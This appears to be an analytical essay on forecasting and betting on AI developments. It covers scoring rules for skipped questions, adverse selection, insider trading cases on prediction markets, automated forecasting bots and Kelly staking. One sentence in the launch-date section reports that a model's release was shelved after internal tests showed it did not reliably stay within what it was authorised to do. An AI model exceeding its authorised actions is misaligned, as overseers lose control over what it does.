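In the second experiment, results were mixed for people who had to choose exactly 25 questions. People who could choose freely answered nearly twice as many with about the same accuracy, so the limit had made the first group leave out questions they could have answered well.

Choosing which questions to answer helped individuals less on the hard questions. Their accuracy rose by five points, but the data fitted no difference somewhat better than a real difference. People who know almost nothing about a set of questions have little to guide their choice, and most people are in that position with questions about AI in 2040.

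Unlike trivia players, forecasters can do research after choosing a question, so what they know when they choose may not predict how well they will do. In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) extended a statistical model that estimates forecasters' ability from their forecasts, so that it also used which questions each person had chosen to answer. These choices added useful information about ability, and good forecasters tended to answer more questions than bad ones.

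This counts against treating frequent abstention as a sign of skill, but *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) cites an earlier result that weakly supports it. In data from the Good Judgment Project, the geopolitical tournament that identified the first superforecasters, people who answered more questions had slightly larger errors. The correlation was only 0.07, so the number of questions answered accounted for about half a percent of the variation in accuracy. That number alone therefore provides almost no information about an individual's accuracy, although it can be of some use in a model that adjusts for other differences.

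Which questions people skip is more informative. Bennett mixed six questions that had no correct answer into 94 ordinary general-knowledge questions and let people skip any of them. People who skipped the impossible questions did better on the rest. Atanasov and Himmelstein give a correlation of −0.46 between skipping such questions and Brier score, where lower is better, so skipping them accounted for about a fifth of the variation in scores. A group that wants to find its best judges could include a few unanswerable questions and check who skips them.

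This research shows that people can often tell which trivia questions they know, and that geopolitical forecasters' choices of which questions to answer carry some information about their skill. None of it reports separate results for AI questions. People who forecast AI could test themselves by recording a quick confidence rating for every question they see, including those they skip, then checking later whether a simple trend forecast would have done worse on the skipped questions than on the ones they answered.

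### How scoring treats a blank

An average Brier score doesn't account for how hard the questions were. Suppose a forecaster knows the true chances of ten events, 95% for five and 60% for the other five. Her expected score is 0.05 on each easy question and 0.24 on each hard one. If she answers all ten, her expected average is 0.14. If she skips the hard half, it falls to 0.05, though she knows nothing more. She could lower it further by adding near-certain questions, such as whether any leading laboratory will release a model this year.

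Atanasov and Himmelstein describe one correction, which takes a forecaster's score on a question, subtracts the average score of everyone who answered it, and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much those scores vary. Easy questions then give no advantage, because everyone does well on them. The method can mislead when forecasters nearly all agree. If almost everyone says 98%, the scores vary so little that someone who says 95% may look much less skilled than the rest.

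Metaculus uses two scores that treat unanswered questions differently. The Baseline score compares a forecast with a flat one, such as 50% on a yes-or-no question. *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores*, the site's 2023 announcement, explains that one ranking adds up Baseline scores over all questions, so anyone who does better than chance misses out on points by leaving a question blank. The Peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question, which suits people who research a few questions in depth.

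A forecaster's Peer score is calculated by taking the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, subtracting the average of the same logarithm for the other forecasters, and multiplying the result by 100. Suppose three people put an event at 50%, 60% and 70%. The table shows a fourth person's scores, rounded to whole points.

| What the fourth person does | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
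|---|---|---|
| Says 80% | +30 | −67 |
| Says 60%, the others' average | +1 | +2 |
| Skips the question | 0 | 0 |

A forecaster who says 80% can expect to gain only if the true chance is above about 69%. Stating the true chance never gives a negative expected score, whatever the others say, so the only reason to skip a question is fear of being less accurate than they are. Copying the average forecast is better than skipping, because it scores at least as well as the individual forecasters do on average.

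Metaculus hides the community forecast at first, so forecasters can't always copy it. The site often uses "spot" scores, which count only the forecast standing at one moment, normally when the community forecast is revealed. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, coverage is 100% for anyone with an active forecast at that moment and 0% for everyone else.

The 2026 contest run by Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX) takes place on Metaculus and ranks entrants by the forecasts they have in place at an early deadline. If it adds up spot Peer scores, as Metaculus tournaments usually do, a skipped question counts as zero, the same as an average entrant's result. Skipping a technical question therefore gives a slightly worse result than entering the community forecast, which is normally better than the average entrant's. An older Metaculus tournament format measured everyone against the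 median forecast instead, so a day without a forecast scored the same as entering the median. That format also tracked coverage separately to reward participation.

Zero is a fair score for declining to answer when a forecaster has nothing to add. But a contest that pays only its top few entrants gives people a reason to answer anyway, because scoring zero on every question won't win a prize, and entrants who finish outside the top few get nothing however badly they score.

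### Are there always odds worth taking?

A long tradition in probability theory treats a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would take either side of a bet on it. If the bet pays $1 when the event happens, someone who puts the event at 30% should buy the bet below 30 cents and sell it above 30 cents. They expect to gain at every price except 30 cents, so on this view a person who refuses every price either hasn't thought about the question or doesn't believe what they say. The economist Alex Tabarrok called a bet "a tax on bullshit" in 2012, when he defended the forecaster Nate Silver for offering to bet on that year's US presidential election. Bryan Caplan has also used bets to hold commentators to their word.

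The argument leaves out the effort of working out an answer. Suppose ten hours of reading would give a bettor an average edge of 5 cents on each of 200 contracts. She would expect to make $10, or $1 an hour. In Chow's terms, if answering a question takes effort worth t, she should answer only when r ≥ 1 − c + t. With c at 0.3 and t at 0.1, the threshold rises from 70% to 80%. She can't know r exactly before doing the work, but a quick look will often show that the work isn't worthwhile.

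A bet can be worth making even if the probability behind it is little more than a guess. If a contract that pays $1 costs 45 cents and the true chance is equally likely to be 30% or 70%, a buyer expects to make 5 cents. A guess becomes a reason to hold back when the price reflects what better-informed people think. Someone who guesses 60%, sees a price of 40 cents, and trusts the price three times as much as her own guess should revise her probability to 45%. Her expected profit then falls from 20 cents to 5, which trading costs could easily use up.

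The best reply to this objection is that someone who accepts a bet may do so because they know something. The objection assumes that the bettor's probability stays the same after someone takes the other side, but their acceptance is itself evidence.

These replies justify declining a bet at odds near one's own probability, but not calling human-level AI by 2030 "virtually certain" and then turning down an even-money bet on it with agreed rules. A commentator who really put the probability at 95% would find that bet attractive unless doubts about the counterparty lowered the figure by 45 points. Someone who dislikes gambling or is short of money can still say which odds would be acceptable, and should use weaker words if none would.

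Someone who bets that AI will kill everyone can't collect if they win. The doubter can instead pay first, with the pessimist repaying a larger sum later if people are still alive. But this is in effect a loan to the pessimist, who may be able to borrow more cheaply elsewhere.

### Refusing a bet, withholding a number and giving a range

A forecaster is right to refuse a bet when the price is close to their own probability, when the other side probably knows more, or when the likely profit wouldn't pay for the work. None of these is a reason to keep the forecast private. A forecaster who puts a benchmark result at 75% when the price is 73 cents can still publish the 75%, have it scored, and learn from the score.

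Withholding the number is right in fewer cases. One is when the question is too vague to settle, such as whether AI will "transform society" by 2030, and the forecaster should then propose a clearer question. Another is when readers would mistake a guess for expert judgement, as when a well-known AI researcher is asked about unemployment. The researcher can point to a published median instead. People sometimes also withhold a number for fear of being wrong, which is a poor reason for anyone who wants to improve at forecasting.

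When someone needs a figure and the forecaster knows something, but not much, the forecaster should give a wide range. Bennett cites research in which people became more accurate by answering precisely when they were sure and more loosely when they weren't. Ajeya Cotra, for example, gave a fivefold range for the 2026 revenue of the leading AI companies. Such a range should come with the chance that it contains the outcome, as hers did. Otherwise the forecaster can claim to have been right about almost anything.

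Ranges work less well for yes-or-no questions. A reader can't tell what to do from "between 20% and 80%", and a Brier score is calculated from a single number. It is better to give 50%, explain that it is based on very little evidence, and say what new evidence would change it.

### Questions that everyone skips

Even when each forecaster chooses questions sensibly, some questions can get few or no answers from the group. In the first of Bennett's trivia experiments, nobody chose seven of the 100 easy questions. Choices were also uneven in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a geopolitical tournament run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, where Bennett's team had about 600 paid forecasters a week. They could at first choose any open question, and after seven weeks 54% of their forecasts were on the most popular quarter of the 111 questions. Some questions had only five forecasts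 after a full week.

The extra forecasts on popular questions added almost no accuracy. In a simulation on the 18 questions already settled, the team capped each question at 75 forecasts, which removed about half of the total. The crowd's average Brier score rose only from 0.189 to 0.190 (lower is better; the same forecasts would score twice as high on Bennett's scale, which runs from 0 to 2).

From the eighth week, forecasters adding a new question could choose only from the ten with the fewest forecasters. After the change, the team's crowd score improved from 0.195 to 0.160, while the score of a comparison team run by IARPA went from 0.175 to 0.173. In Bennett's statistical test, the data were equally compatible with limited choice having helped and with it having had no effect. There is no sign that sending people to neglected questions made the crowd worse.

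The neglected AI questions are likely to be distant ones, which were already scarce in Metaculus's 2023 analysis. A forecaster who declines everything more than a year away may have an excellent record, but governments will still make decisions about power stations, schools and research budgets that depend on what AI can do in ten years. If careful forecasters stay silent, officials will hear mainly from less careful ones. Without long-range forecasts recorded now, nobody will be able to check in 2036 which methods worked.

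Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a way to score such forecasts before the outcome is known, using "proxy" scores that measure how far a person's forecast is from the crowd's. In a study of 175 people forecasting 11 events, those closer to the crowd tended to be more accurate. The correlation between distance and error was 0.66 on the same questions, and averaged 0.44 when the researchers compared distance on some questions with error on others. A tournament with questions about AI in 2040 could use proxy scores to give forecasters some feedback within weeks. But the method depends on the crowd not being wrong in a consistent direction. Anyone who foresaw the 2022 jump on MATH a year ahead would have received a very poor proxy score despite being right.

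A forecasting group could instead let its members choose most of their questions and assign each member one neglected long-range question a year. Members would give a number or a range, their main reason, and an earlier event that would change their mind, without having to bet. The group could then score the earlier events as they come due.

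## What if the other side of the bet knows more?

Unlike a forecast, a bet needs someone to take the other side, and the person most eager to do so may already know the answer. Economists call this problem adverse selection, meaning that an offered bet attracts mainly people who know it favours them.

Suppose an outsider correctly estimates a 60% chance that a laboratory will release a certain model this month. She offers 45 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it does, so she expects to make 15 cents. One trader sees her offer. There is a 20% chance that he works at the laboratory and knows whether the model is coming, in which case he sells to her only if it isn't. If he doesn't work there, he knows nothing special and has a 50% chance of selling.

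In 100 such months, the model comes out in 60. In those 60, insiders refuse to sell and uninformed traders sell her 24 contracts (60 × 0.8 × 0.5). In the other 40, insiders sell her 8 contracts and uninformed traders sell her 16, which also makes 24. She therefore wins only half of her accepted bets, and her expected profit falls to 5 cents.

| Chance that the trader is an insider | Chance of a release if the trader sells | Buyer's expected result at 45 cents |
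|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | Gain of 15 cents |
| 20% | 50% | Gain of 5 cents |
| 40% | 39% | Loss of 6 cents |

Her forecast of the release is equally accurate in every row, but she would be wrong to use it as her chance of winning, because she would have won in most of the months when nobody sells to her.

The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey extended this reasoning in 1982 with their no-trade theorem. They showed that private information alone won't lead people to trade if they are all rational, know that the others are too, and would agree on the probabilities if they had the same information. The theorem assumes that these people have already made any trades they want for other reasons, such as insurance.

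For example, Ann and Ben both think a model release is 50% likely. Ann then hears a rumour that moves her to 70%, and Ben hears a separate, equally reliable one that moves him to 30%. A bet at 50 cents looks good to both. But Ann can infer from Ben's willingness to sell that he has heard something discouraging, and Ben can likewise infer that she has heard something encouraging. Once each allows for the other's rumour, both return to 50% and have no reason to bet.

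The argument still works if neither knows how reliable the other's rumour is. Across all the situations in which both would accept the bet, Ben loses whatever Ann wins. Since they started with the same probabilities, their average winnings must add up to zero, or less after fees. They can't both expect to gain, so for someone who understands this, the other's offer to bet is a reason to decline.

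People do trade, because those conditions rarely hold. Some start from different beliefs. Bryan Caplan and Matthew Barnett both knew that ChatGPT had earned a D on Caplan's exam, but disagreed about what that implied. Others want insurance. A translation agency that would lose customers to a better model could sensibly buy a contract that pays out if the model is released, even if the contract is slightly overpriced. Many people bet for fun, and some are simply wrong. Before accepting a bet, an outsider needs some reason to think the other side falls into one of these groups.

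### What keeps outsiders in a market

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer with long experience of sports betting and prediction markets, listed five conditions for a thriving market in a 2018 essay:

- The outcome must be clearly defined, including unlikely cases.
- The market must settle quickly. By his account, bettors usually stake about ten times as much on a single game as on a team's total wins for the season.
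- The market must be likely to settle at all. He used to bet on the combined scores of a day's baseball games, and one rained-out game could cancel a bet that he had all but won.
- Other traders must not have much important hidden information.
- There must be sources of disagreement and interest, which he also calls "Suckers at the Table". Without people who trade for fun, for insurance or by mistake, or a sponsor who subsidises the market, skilled traders have nobody to profit from.

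Hidden information damages a market because outsiders know it may exist. When Mowshowitz sees a price that looks wrong in such a market, he assumes he has missed something and leaves. He describes other traders who work out which bet would look right to an outsider and then bet the opposite way.

Many AI questions easily attract casual bettors, because people have strong opinions about which company is ahead and when human-level AI will arrive, and some will bet money on them. Technical questions, such as a model's score on a specialist benchmark, attract fewer casual bettors, so a newcomer is more likely to bet against someone who follows the subject closely.

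Hidden information is a bigger obstacle. AI labs know their own launch plans, and often their models' test scores, before anyone else does. The public is most interested in new products from famous companies, which are also the events insiders know most about. Choosing questions that settle quickly can make the problem worse. By the week before a launch, many employees know the date, though perhaps nobody did a year earlier.

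Mowshowitz thought that hidden information was usually an "outright veto" on a market, though enough casual trading might keep one going. His example was a betting market on the winner of the first season of the television contest *Survivor*, which closed after the production crew found it. Markets have since grown enough for the exception to matter. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reports that Kalshi now runs markets on *Survivor*, and that bettors picked the winner of a recent season with remarkable accuracy months after filming. Outsiders therefore can't assume that a busy market has no insiders.

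### Secrets, personal decisions and catastrophes

Allensworth (2009), in *Prediction Markets and Law*, started from the opposite worry, that insiders will stay away, and argued that markets do worst on the questions for which governments most need forecasts.

Betting markets can draw out inside information when insiders risk little by betting. Hewlett-Packard's sales staff tended to understate their expected sales so that they wouldn't miss their targets. When the company let employees bet on sales, the market beat the official forecast about three-quarters of the time. But a White House aide who knows who the next Supreme Court nominee will be would risk a career by betting, and may keep quiet no matter how much the market could pay. In 2005, hours before President Bush nominated John Roberts, a contract on another judge, Edith Clement, was trading at 80 cents. Many traders were repeating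 rumours from people who had also only heard them.

Allensworth also gives that nomination as an example of markets' weakness at forecasting one person's choice. They do better when an outcome adds up many people's actions, as an election or a sales total does. Traders also gave Karl Rove, an adviser to Bush, a 65% chance of being indicted, which he never was, and expected John McCain to choose Tim Pawlenty rather than Sarah Palin as his running mate in 2008. A few famous misses can't establish how well markets forecast such decisions, because events priced at 80% should fail to happen one time in five. That would require comparing prices with outcomes for many personal decisions.

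Markets on rare catastrophes have other problems. Bettors often overpay for unlikely outcomes, and few will do serious research for a payment that will almost certainly never come. Traders can also lose money because their warning worked. If they pushed up the price of "an AI system causes a major disaster by 2030" and governments responded by preventing the disaster, their contracts would be worthless. Allensworth suggests markets on more ordinary events that affect the risk, such as disease outbreaks. For AI, an equivalent might be a market on the number of serious incidents companies report in a year.

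Mowshowitz and Allensworth can both be right, because they are concerned with different users of the market. When insiders bet, they may improve a price that might otherwise be a poor forecast, but outsiders are more likely to lose money because they no longer face only people who are as ignorant as they are.

### The cases at OpenAI and Google

Some employees of AI companies seem to have traded on inside information despite the risk. OpenAI dismissed an employee in February 2026 after an internal investigation. According to WIRED, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, told staff in a message that the person had used confidential company information in connection with prediction markets such as Polymarket. A spokesperson confirmed that company policy forbids this, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed the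 person's name or trades.

The company had recently updated its policy to ban such bets explicitly, according to Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026). But Semafor contacted more than 100 companies, law firms, banks and other organisations, and found few with explicit rules on prediction markets.

The evidence of wider insider trading around OpenAI's launches is weaker. Polymarket records trades on a public blockchain, which shows the account, or "wallet", behind each trade but not its owner's name. Gizmodo reports that the data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as possible insider trades, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*, the firm looked at each wallet's age, trading history and stake size.

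In the most striking group, 13 new wallets staked more than $309,000, about $24,000 each, in the hours before OpenAI introduced its web browser. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) also describes a new wallet that made over $16,000 in November 2023 by betting that Sam Altman would return as OpenAI's chief executive, then stopped trading. These patterns are suspicious, but they don't identify the traders. One person can own several wallets, traders may act on a leak that is already public, and searching years of trades for large, well-timed bets will also turn up some lucky ones.

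The most detailed allegations are against Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer at Google. On 27 May 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against him of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that he used a confidential internal tool to look up search data, then bet on Polymarket under the name AlphaRaccoon. He allegedly risked about $2.75 million and made about $1.2 million between 15 October and 4 December 2025.

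Many of the Google employee's alleged bets were about the company's list of the year's most-searched people. According to OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026), he backed the singer d4vd to come first when most traders gave that almost no chance. Fortune (2026) describes a far larger bet, of $937,688, that Bianca Censori would not come first, at an implied probability of about 85%. That must be the price of the "no" contracts he bought, because at 85 cents each they would have earned about $165,000, while at 15 cents the profit would have exceeded $5 million, several times his alleged total. Without the search data, a trader who thought Censori had a 20% chance of coming first could reasonably sell "no" contracts at 85 cents, since they would seem to be worth only 80.

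On 2 September 2026, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026). He also faces a civil suit from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator (CBS News, *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*).

| Case | What is established | What is alleged or suspected |
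|---|---|---|
| OpenAI employee | OpenAI dismissed the person and says they misused confidential information. | The trades and any profit are undisclosed, and OpenAI's finding comes from its own investigation. |
| Wallets around OpenAI launches | The blockchain shows when the wallets traded and how much they staked. | The owners had inside information. |
| Google engineer | Prosecutors have charged him. | He used confidential data and made about $1.2 million from it. |

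An engineer who can see launch dates or test results would have the same advantage in a market on his employer's next model as an insider has in a bet on a celebrity.

Exchanges do look for insiders. ABC News reports that Kalshi opened more than 200 insider-trading investigations in 2025 and more than that in the first three months of 2026. For election markets, the company compares traders' names with public lists of campaign staff. But nobody publishes a comparable list of the employees, contractors, business partners and outside testers who know when a model will launch.

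### Why launch dates favour insiders

In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had been planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

An outsider forecasting an October release could have used the usual gap between OpenAI's previous launches to justify a fairly high probability. But those dates couldn't have revealed the test results or how executives would respond to them. Staff who had seen the results had good reason to lower their estimates, and once the executives had decided, anyone who knew could have sold "yes" contracts at almost any price. These informed sellers would have made it easiest for the outsider to buy when buying was a mistake.

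Even insiders may be unable to forecast a launch before testing ends, because it depends on a decision nobody has made yet. Their advantage is greatest between the decision and the announcement. A market on a named model's release date has two of the problems Allensworth describes, because the outcome depends on secret information and on a choice by a few people. By contrast, knowing one company's secret gives a trader little help in predicting whether at least one leading laboratory will release a model within a year.

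A company's public statements don't necessarily give bettors the information insiders have. Varona (2026), in *Alphabet Hit With Investor Suit Over Gemini Release Lag*, reports an investor's claim that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made Gemini 3.5 Pro appear on course for a successful launch when its training results were disappointing. The court has yet to test that claim. If it is true, bettors who relied on his optimistic statements had worse information than people inside the company.

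### Competing with automated traders

A counterparty with no private information can also have an advantage by reading public information faster. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 essay on Scott Alexander's blog, describes automated forecasters built from general AI models. Software guides the model through a long research process, often with several copies working on different parts of a question. One such system, from the company FutureSearch, took five minutes and $8 to forecast whether colds would become half as common by 2040.

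The founder of another company, Preseen, told the essay's author that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch said it was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rose. The author believes them, but the essay includes no independent audit of the founders' figures.

If the figures are complete, the Kalshi result is unlikely to be luck alone. Someone who makes only fair bets has at most about a 1 in 57,000 chance of multiplying their money by 57,000, as happened here, before losing it all. Tens of thousands of people would have had to try for one to be likely to succeed by chance. The calculation can't rule out later deposits or trading costs that the founder didn't mention.

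Metaculus's comparisons seem to be evidence against such profits. In each of four quarterly contests from July 2024 to June 2025, a team of its professional forecasters outscored a team of the best bots. The average gap ranged from about 9 to 20 points, although the smallest could have been due to chance. A 20-point gap means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about four-fifths of the probability the professionals did.

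Newer systems are closer to the professionals. The essay extends Metaculus's trend to July 2026, adds an allowance for the research software, and estimates that the best bots score about 31 points, against 36 for the professionals. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which had about 50 questions, people took the first two places and Preseen's bot came third. Partway through the summer contest, the bot was 40th. Rankings over 50 questions depend heavily on luck, so neither place is strong evidence of the bot's skill.

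A bot can be less accurate than the best human forecasters and still make money, because it only has to be more accurate than the price. It can also check far more contracts. Suppose a person finds an average edge of 6 cents on five contracts a week, while a bot finds 2 cents on 300. If each buys 100 of every contract, the person expects to make $30 a week and the bot $600. The Metaculus results are compatible with the founders' reports, because Metaculus measures accuracy on a shared set of questions, while the founders report profits from questions their systems picked. The Kalshi founder said he couldn't repeat his gains, because his system had taken most of the easy profits and similar systems were now competing for the rest.

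A person betting on AI is most likely to miss opportunities that depend on reading a public page quickly. If a laboratory publishes a record benchmark score in the morning and the relevant contract is still at yesterday's price in the afternoon, the bettor should check whether the score counts under the contract's rules before buying. Leaving an old offer open is also dangerous, because a program can accept it seconds after news comes out, before the person who made the offer has seen the news.

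An $8 automated forecast may correct a careless mistake, but it gives little edge over other traders who can buy the same forecast. People may keep more of an advantage on unusual, slow-moving questions, where bots have less of a track record. Partly for that reason, the essayist rejected two systems' forecasts of 1% and 2.2% for a US-China treaty to slow AI. He had also worked and hoped for the treaty, so his disagreement is weak evidence that the bots were wrong.

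### Which AI questions are most exposed to insiders?

Nobody has measured insider trading across kinds of AI question. The ranking below is a judgement based on who can learn the answer early and how long they can keep it from other traders.

| Exposure | Kind of question | Who may know first |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Launch dates, product names and announcements | Employees, business partners and testers, often days or weeks ahead |
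| High | A company's risk ratings, appointments and dismissals | Executives, directors and the staff who advise them |
| High | A private company's revenue | Finance staff, investors and bankers |
| Medium | Benchmark records | The laboratory, and any outside group that runs the test |
| Medium to low | Legislation | Negotiators and their staff, though a public vote still has to follow |
| Low | Official statistics, such as economic output | A few officials shortly before publication |
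| Lowest | AI's effects decades from now | Nobody |

The details of a contract can change its place in this order. A benchmark question is much safer if the model to be tested doesn't exist yet than if a lab has already run the test and is writing the announcement. Revenue questions become less exposed once a company publishes audited accounts, because all bettors can then work from the same past figures, although staff still see the current quarter first.

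A question isn't worth betting on just because insiders have little advantage. No one has secret knowledge of the economy in 2050, for example, but we also lack forecasters with a good record at that range. Official statistics are more promising because they add up millions of people's decisions, and outsiders can study a long public series, although the automated traders can study it too.

### Using the price without betting

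Informed trading makes betting dangerous, but it can help someone who only wants a forecast. Suppose a company is deciding whether to buy a year's access to an AI service now or wait for a model that may launch next month. If insiders push the price of a bet on the launch from 40 to 80 cents, the company learns something useful without losing money to them. It should usually move its own estimate of the chance of a launch towards that price.

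The price helps only if informed people trade enough to move it, and they may keep their bets small to avoid detection. A jump in price may also come from a rumour, as it did with Judge Clement, or from someone trying to influence opinion. Allensworth describes two sustained attempts in 2004 to manipulate an election market. Before changing its plans, the company should check whether the new price lasts and whether public news explains it. It should give a jump without news less weight than a price that has held for several days of heavy trading, because either an insider or a manipulator could have caused the jump.

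Mowshowitz objects that insiders can make the price less informative over time. An employee's trade improves today's forecast of a launch, but if outside analysts keep losing to employees, they will stop contributing what they know about the wider industry. A laboratory could avoid this problem by running a market for its own staff, as Hewlett-Packard did to forecast sales. Employees would reveal what they know without taking money from the public, although outsiders would benefit only if the laboratory published the price.

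## How big must an advantage be to justify a stake?

Suppose a contract has passed the other tests: its rules are clear, the forecaster has a good record on similar questions, and nobody is likely to know the answer already. She thinks the event has a 55% chance of happening, and the contract costs 40 cents. She still has to decide whether a 15-point gap is enough to act on, and how much of her money to risk.

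### From an edge to a stake

Let p be the bettor's probability and q the price. If she buys, she gains 1 − q with probability p and loses q otherwise, so her expected profit is p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q. This simplifies to p − q, or 15 cents a contract in the example.

If she cared only about expected profit, she would put all her money into every such contract, and she would have a 45% chance of losing everything on the first one. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what share of their money a bettor should stake to make it grow fastest in the long run. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) expresses his result in terms of market prices.

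If the bettor stakes a fraction f of her funds, the bet multiplies them by 1 − f + f/q when she wins and by 1 − f when she loses. These factors multiply from one bet to the next, so she should maximise the average of their logarithms:

p ln(1 − f + f/q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives the Kelly stake, f = (p − q)/(1 − q). If p is below q, she should bet against the event, with a stake of (q − p)/q.

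In the example, the Kelly stake is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. With $1,000 set aside for betting, she spends $250 on 625 contracts. She then has $1,375 if the event happens and $750 if it doesn't. The table shows the average log growth per bet for three stakes, and what $1,000 would typically become after ten such bets in a row.

| Stake | Log growth if her 55% is right | $1,000 after ten bets | Log growth if the price's 40% is right | $1,000 after ten bets |
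|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (half Kelly) | +0.034 | $1,411 | −0.011 | $892 |
| 25% (Kelly) | +0.046 | $1,579 | −0.045 | $636 |
| 50% (double Kelly) | −0.004 | $960 | −0.192 | $147 |

A bettor who stakes the full Kelly amount gains about as much if her probability is correct as she loses if the market price is correct. Halving the stake keeps about three-quarters of the gain and removes about three-quarters of the loss. Doubling the full stake is a mistake even if her probability is correct, because losses shrink her funds faster than wins restore them.

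Kelly's result is that, over enough bets, someone who always stakes the Kelly fraction will almost certainly end up richer than someone with the same beliefs who stakes differently. A person who finds five good AI contracts a year would need many years to place that many bets, which is another reason to stake less than the Kelly fraction.

### Averaging with the price

Suppose the bettor thinks her estimate of 55% and the market's 40% are equally likely to be right. The average log growth per bet is then almost exactly zero at the full Kelly stake and about 0.012 at half that stake.

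Beygelzimer and colleagues show why half is the right amount. Staking a fraction λ of the Kelly amount is the same as staking the full amount on a revised probability, p′ = λp + (1 − λ)q. Half Kelly therefore means averaging 55% with 40% and betting as if the chance were 47.5%. Many professional gamblers bet a fraction of Kelly because the full stake makes their funds swing too much, but in Beygelzimer and colleagues' interpretation, the fraction measures how far they trust themselves against the market.

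The bettor should base that weight on a track record. If her opinion rests on as much evidence as t past trials and the market's rests on t′, the weight is λ = t/(t + t′). Few people can count the market's evidence, so Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest starting with some weight and updating it after each outcome. The bettor multiplies her own weight by the probability she gave to what happened, multiplies the market's weight by the probability implied by the market price, and rescales the two to sum to 1.

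If her weight starts at 50% and the event in the example happens, it rises to 0.55/(0.55 + 0.40), or 58%. If the event doesn't happen, it falls to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.60), or 43%.

This is equivalent to keeping half the money in cash and making full Kelly bets with the other half, without ever moving money between the two. Before fees, she can therefore never lose more than half of her original funds. She can also apply the rule on paper by recording her probability and the price for every contract she studies, including those she doesn't buy. This builds a record much faster than betting does. If her skill at forecasting benchmarks and company revenue differs, she should keep a separate weight for each.

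Most people should expect to end up with a low weight on their own forecasts. In the online contest ProbabilitySports, the simple average of everyone's forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants. That figure doesn't apply exactly to AI markets, because a market price isn't a simple average and some of these markets have few traders. Still, a beginner who gives her own forecast even half the weight is claiming a lot of skill.

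### The no-trade band

A market has two prices at any moment. The ask is what a buyer must pay now, the bid is what a seller can get now, and the gap between them is the spread. Exchanges also charge fees. The bettor should do nothing while her averaged probability lies inside a band around these prices:

- Buy "yes" only if p′ is above the ask plus the fee plus a margin for doubt.
- Buy "no" only if p′ is below the bid minus the fee minus the same margin.

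On the two largest exchanges, a trader who accepts an existing offer at price q pays a fee per contract equal to a fixed rate times q(1 − q). The fee is highest at 50 cents and falls as the price approaches $0 or $1. Kalshi's rate is 0.07, according to River Markets, a company that sells trading services. Polymarket's rate on technology markets is 0.05, up from 0.04 before 20 November 2026.

| Price of the contract | Kalshi's fee | Polymarket's fee (technology) |
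|---|---|---|
| 10 or 90 cents | 0.63 cents | 0.45 cents |
| 30 or 70 cents | 1.47 cents | 1.05 cents |
| 50 cents | 1.75 cents | 1.25 cents |

The margin for doubt covers errors that don't average out over many bets. A bettor tends to pick the contracts on which she disagrees most with the market, and these will include a large share of her worst mistakes. She may also have misread a contract's rules. She can set the margin by comparing her past expectations with her results. If she expected to make 8 cents a contract on average and made 5, the margin should be about 3 cents. If she has no results to compare, it should be larger.

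Suppose the bid is 38 cents, the ask is 42 cents and the margin is 3 cents. With Kalshi's fees included, the range in which a bettor should not trade runs from about 33% to 47%. If her own estimate is 55% and she weights it equally with the 40% midpoint, she gets 47.5%, just enough to buy. If she gives her estimate only a third of the weight, she gets 45% and should not trade.

Costs also reduce the stake. The first bettor pays 43.7 cents, including the fee, so her Kelly stake is (0.475 − 0.437)/(1 − 0.437), or just under 7% of her funds. Her original stake, based on a 15-point edge, was 25%.

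She could avoid the spread by posting her own offer at 39 cents and waiting. Polymarket charges no fee when someone accepts such an offer, and Kalshi charges about a quarter of its normal rate. But a waiting offer is more exposed to adverse selection.

### Money tied up for years

A bettor's advantage must also cover the interest she gives up while her money is tied up. Suppose a contract asks whether some dramatic AI event will happen within two years, and "no" costs 90 cents. A bettor who is 95% sure of "no" has an apparent edge of 5 cents. But 90 cents in a safe account at 4% a year would grow to 0.90 × 1.04², or 97.3 cents. She has to be more than 97% confident before she can expect the bet to do better than the account, even without fees.

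A buyer who pays price q and waits t years needs the probability of winning, p, to exceed q(1 + r)ᵗ, where r is the safe interest rate. At 90 cents and 4%, the required probability reaches 100% after about two years and eight months. With a longer wait, even someone who knew the answer was "no" would earn more from an account paying 4% than from buying "no".

A buyer on the other side ties up only 10 cents for a "yes" contract and needs a chance of just 10.8% to break even after two years. At these prices, anyone who puts the chance between 2.7% and 10.8% has no financial reason to trade. If a contract on a distant AI event trades at 10 cents, traders may think the event has a 10% chance, or they may think it has a 4% chance and not want to lock up 90 cents to correct the price.

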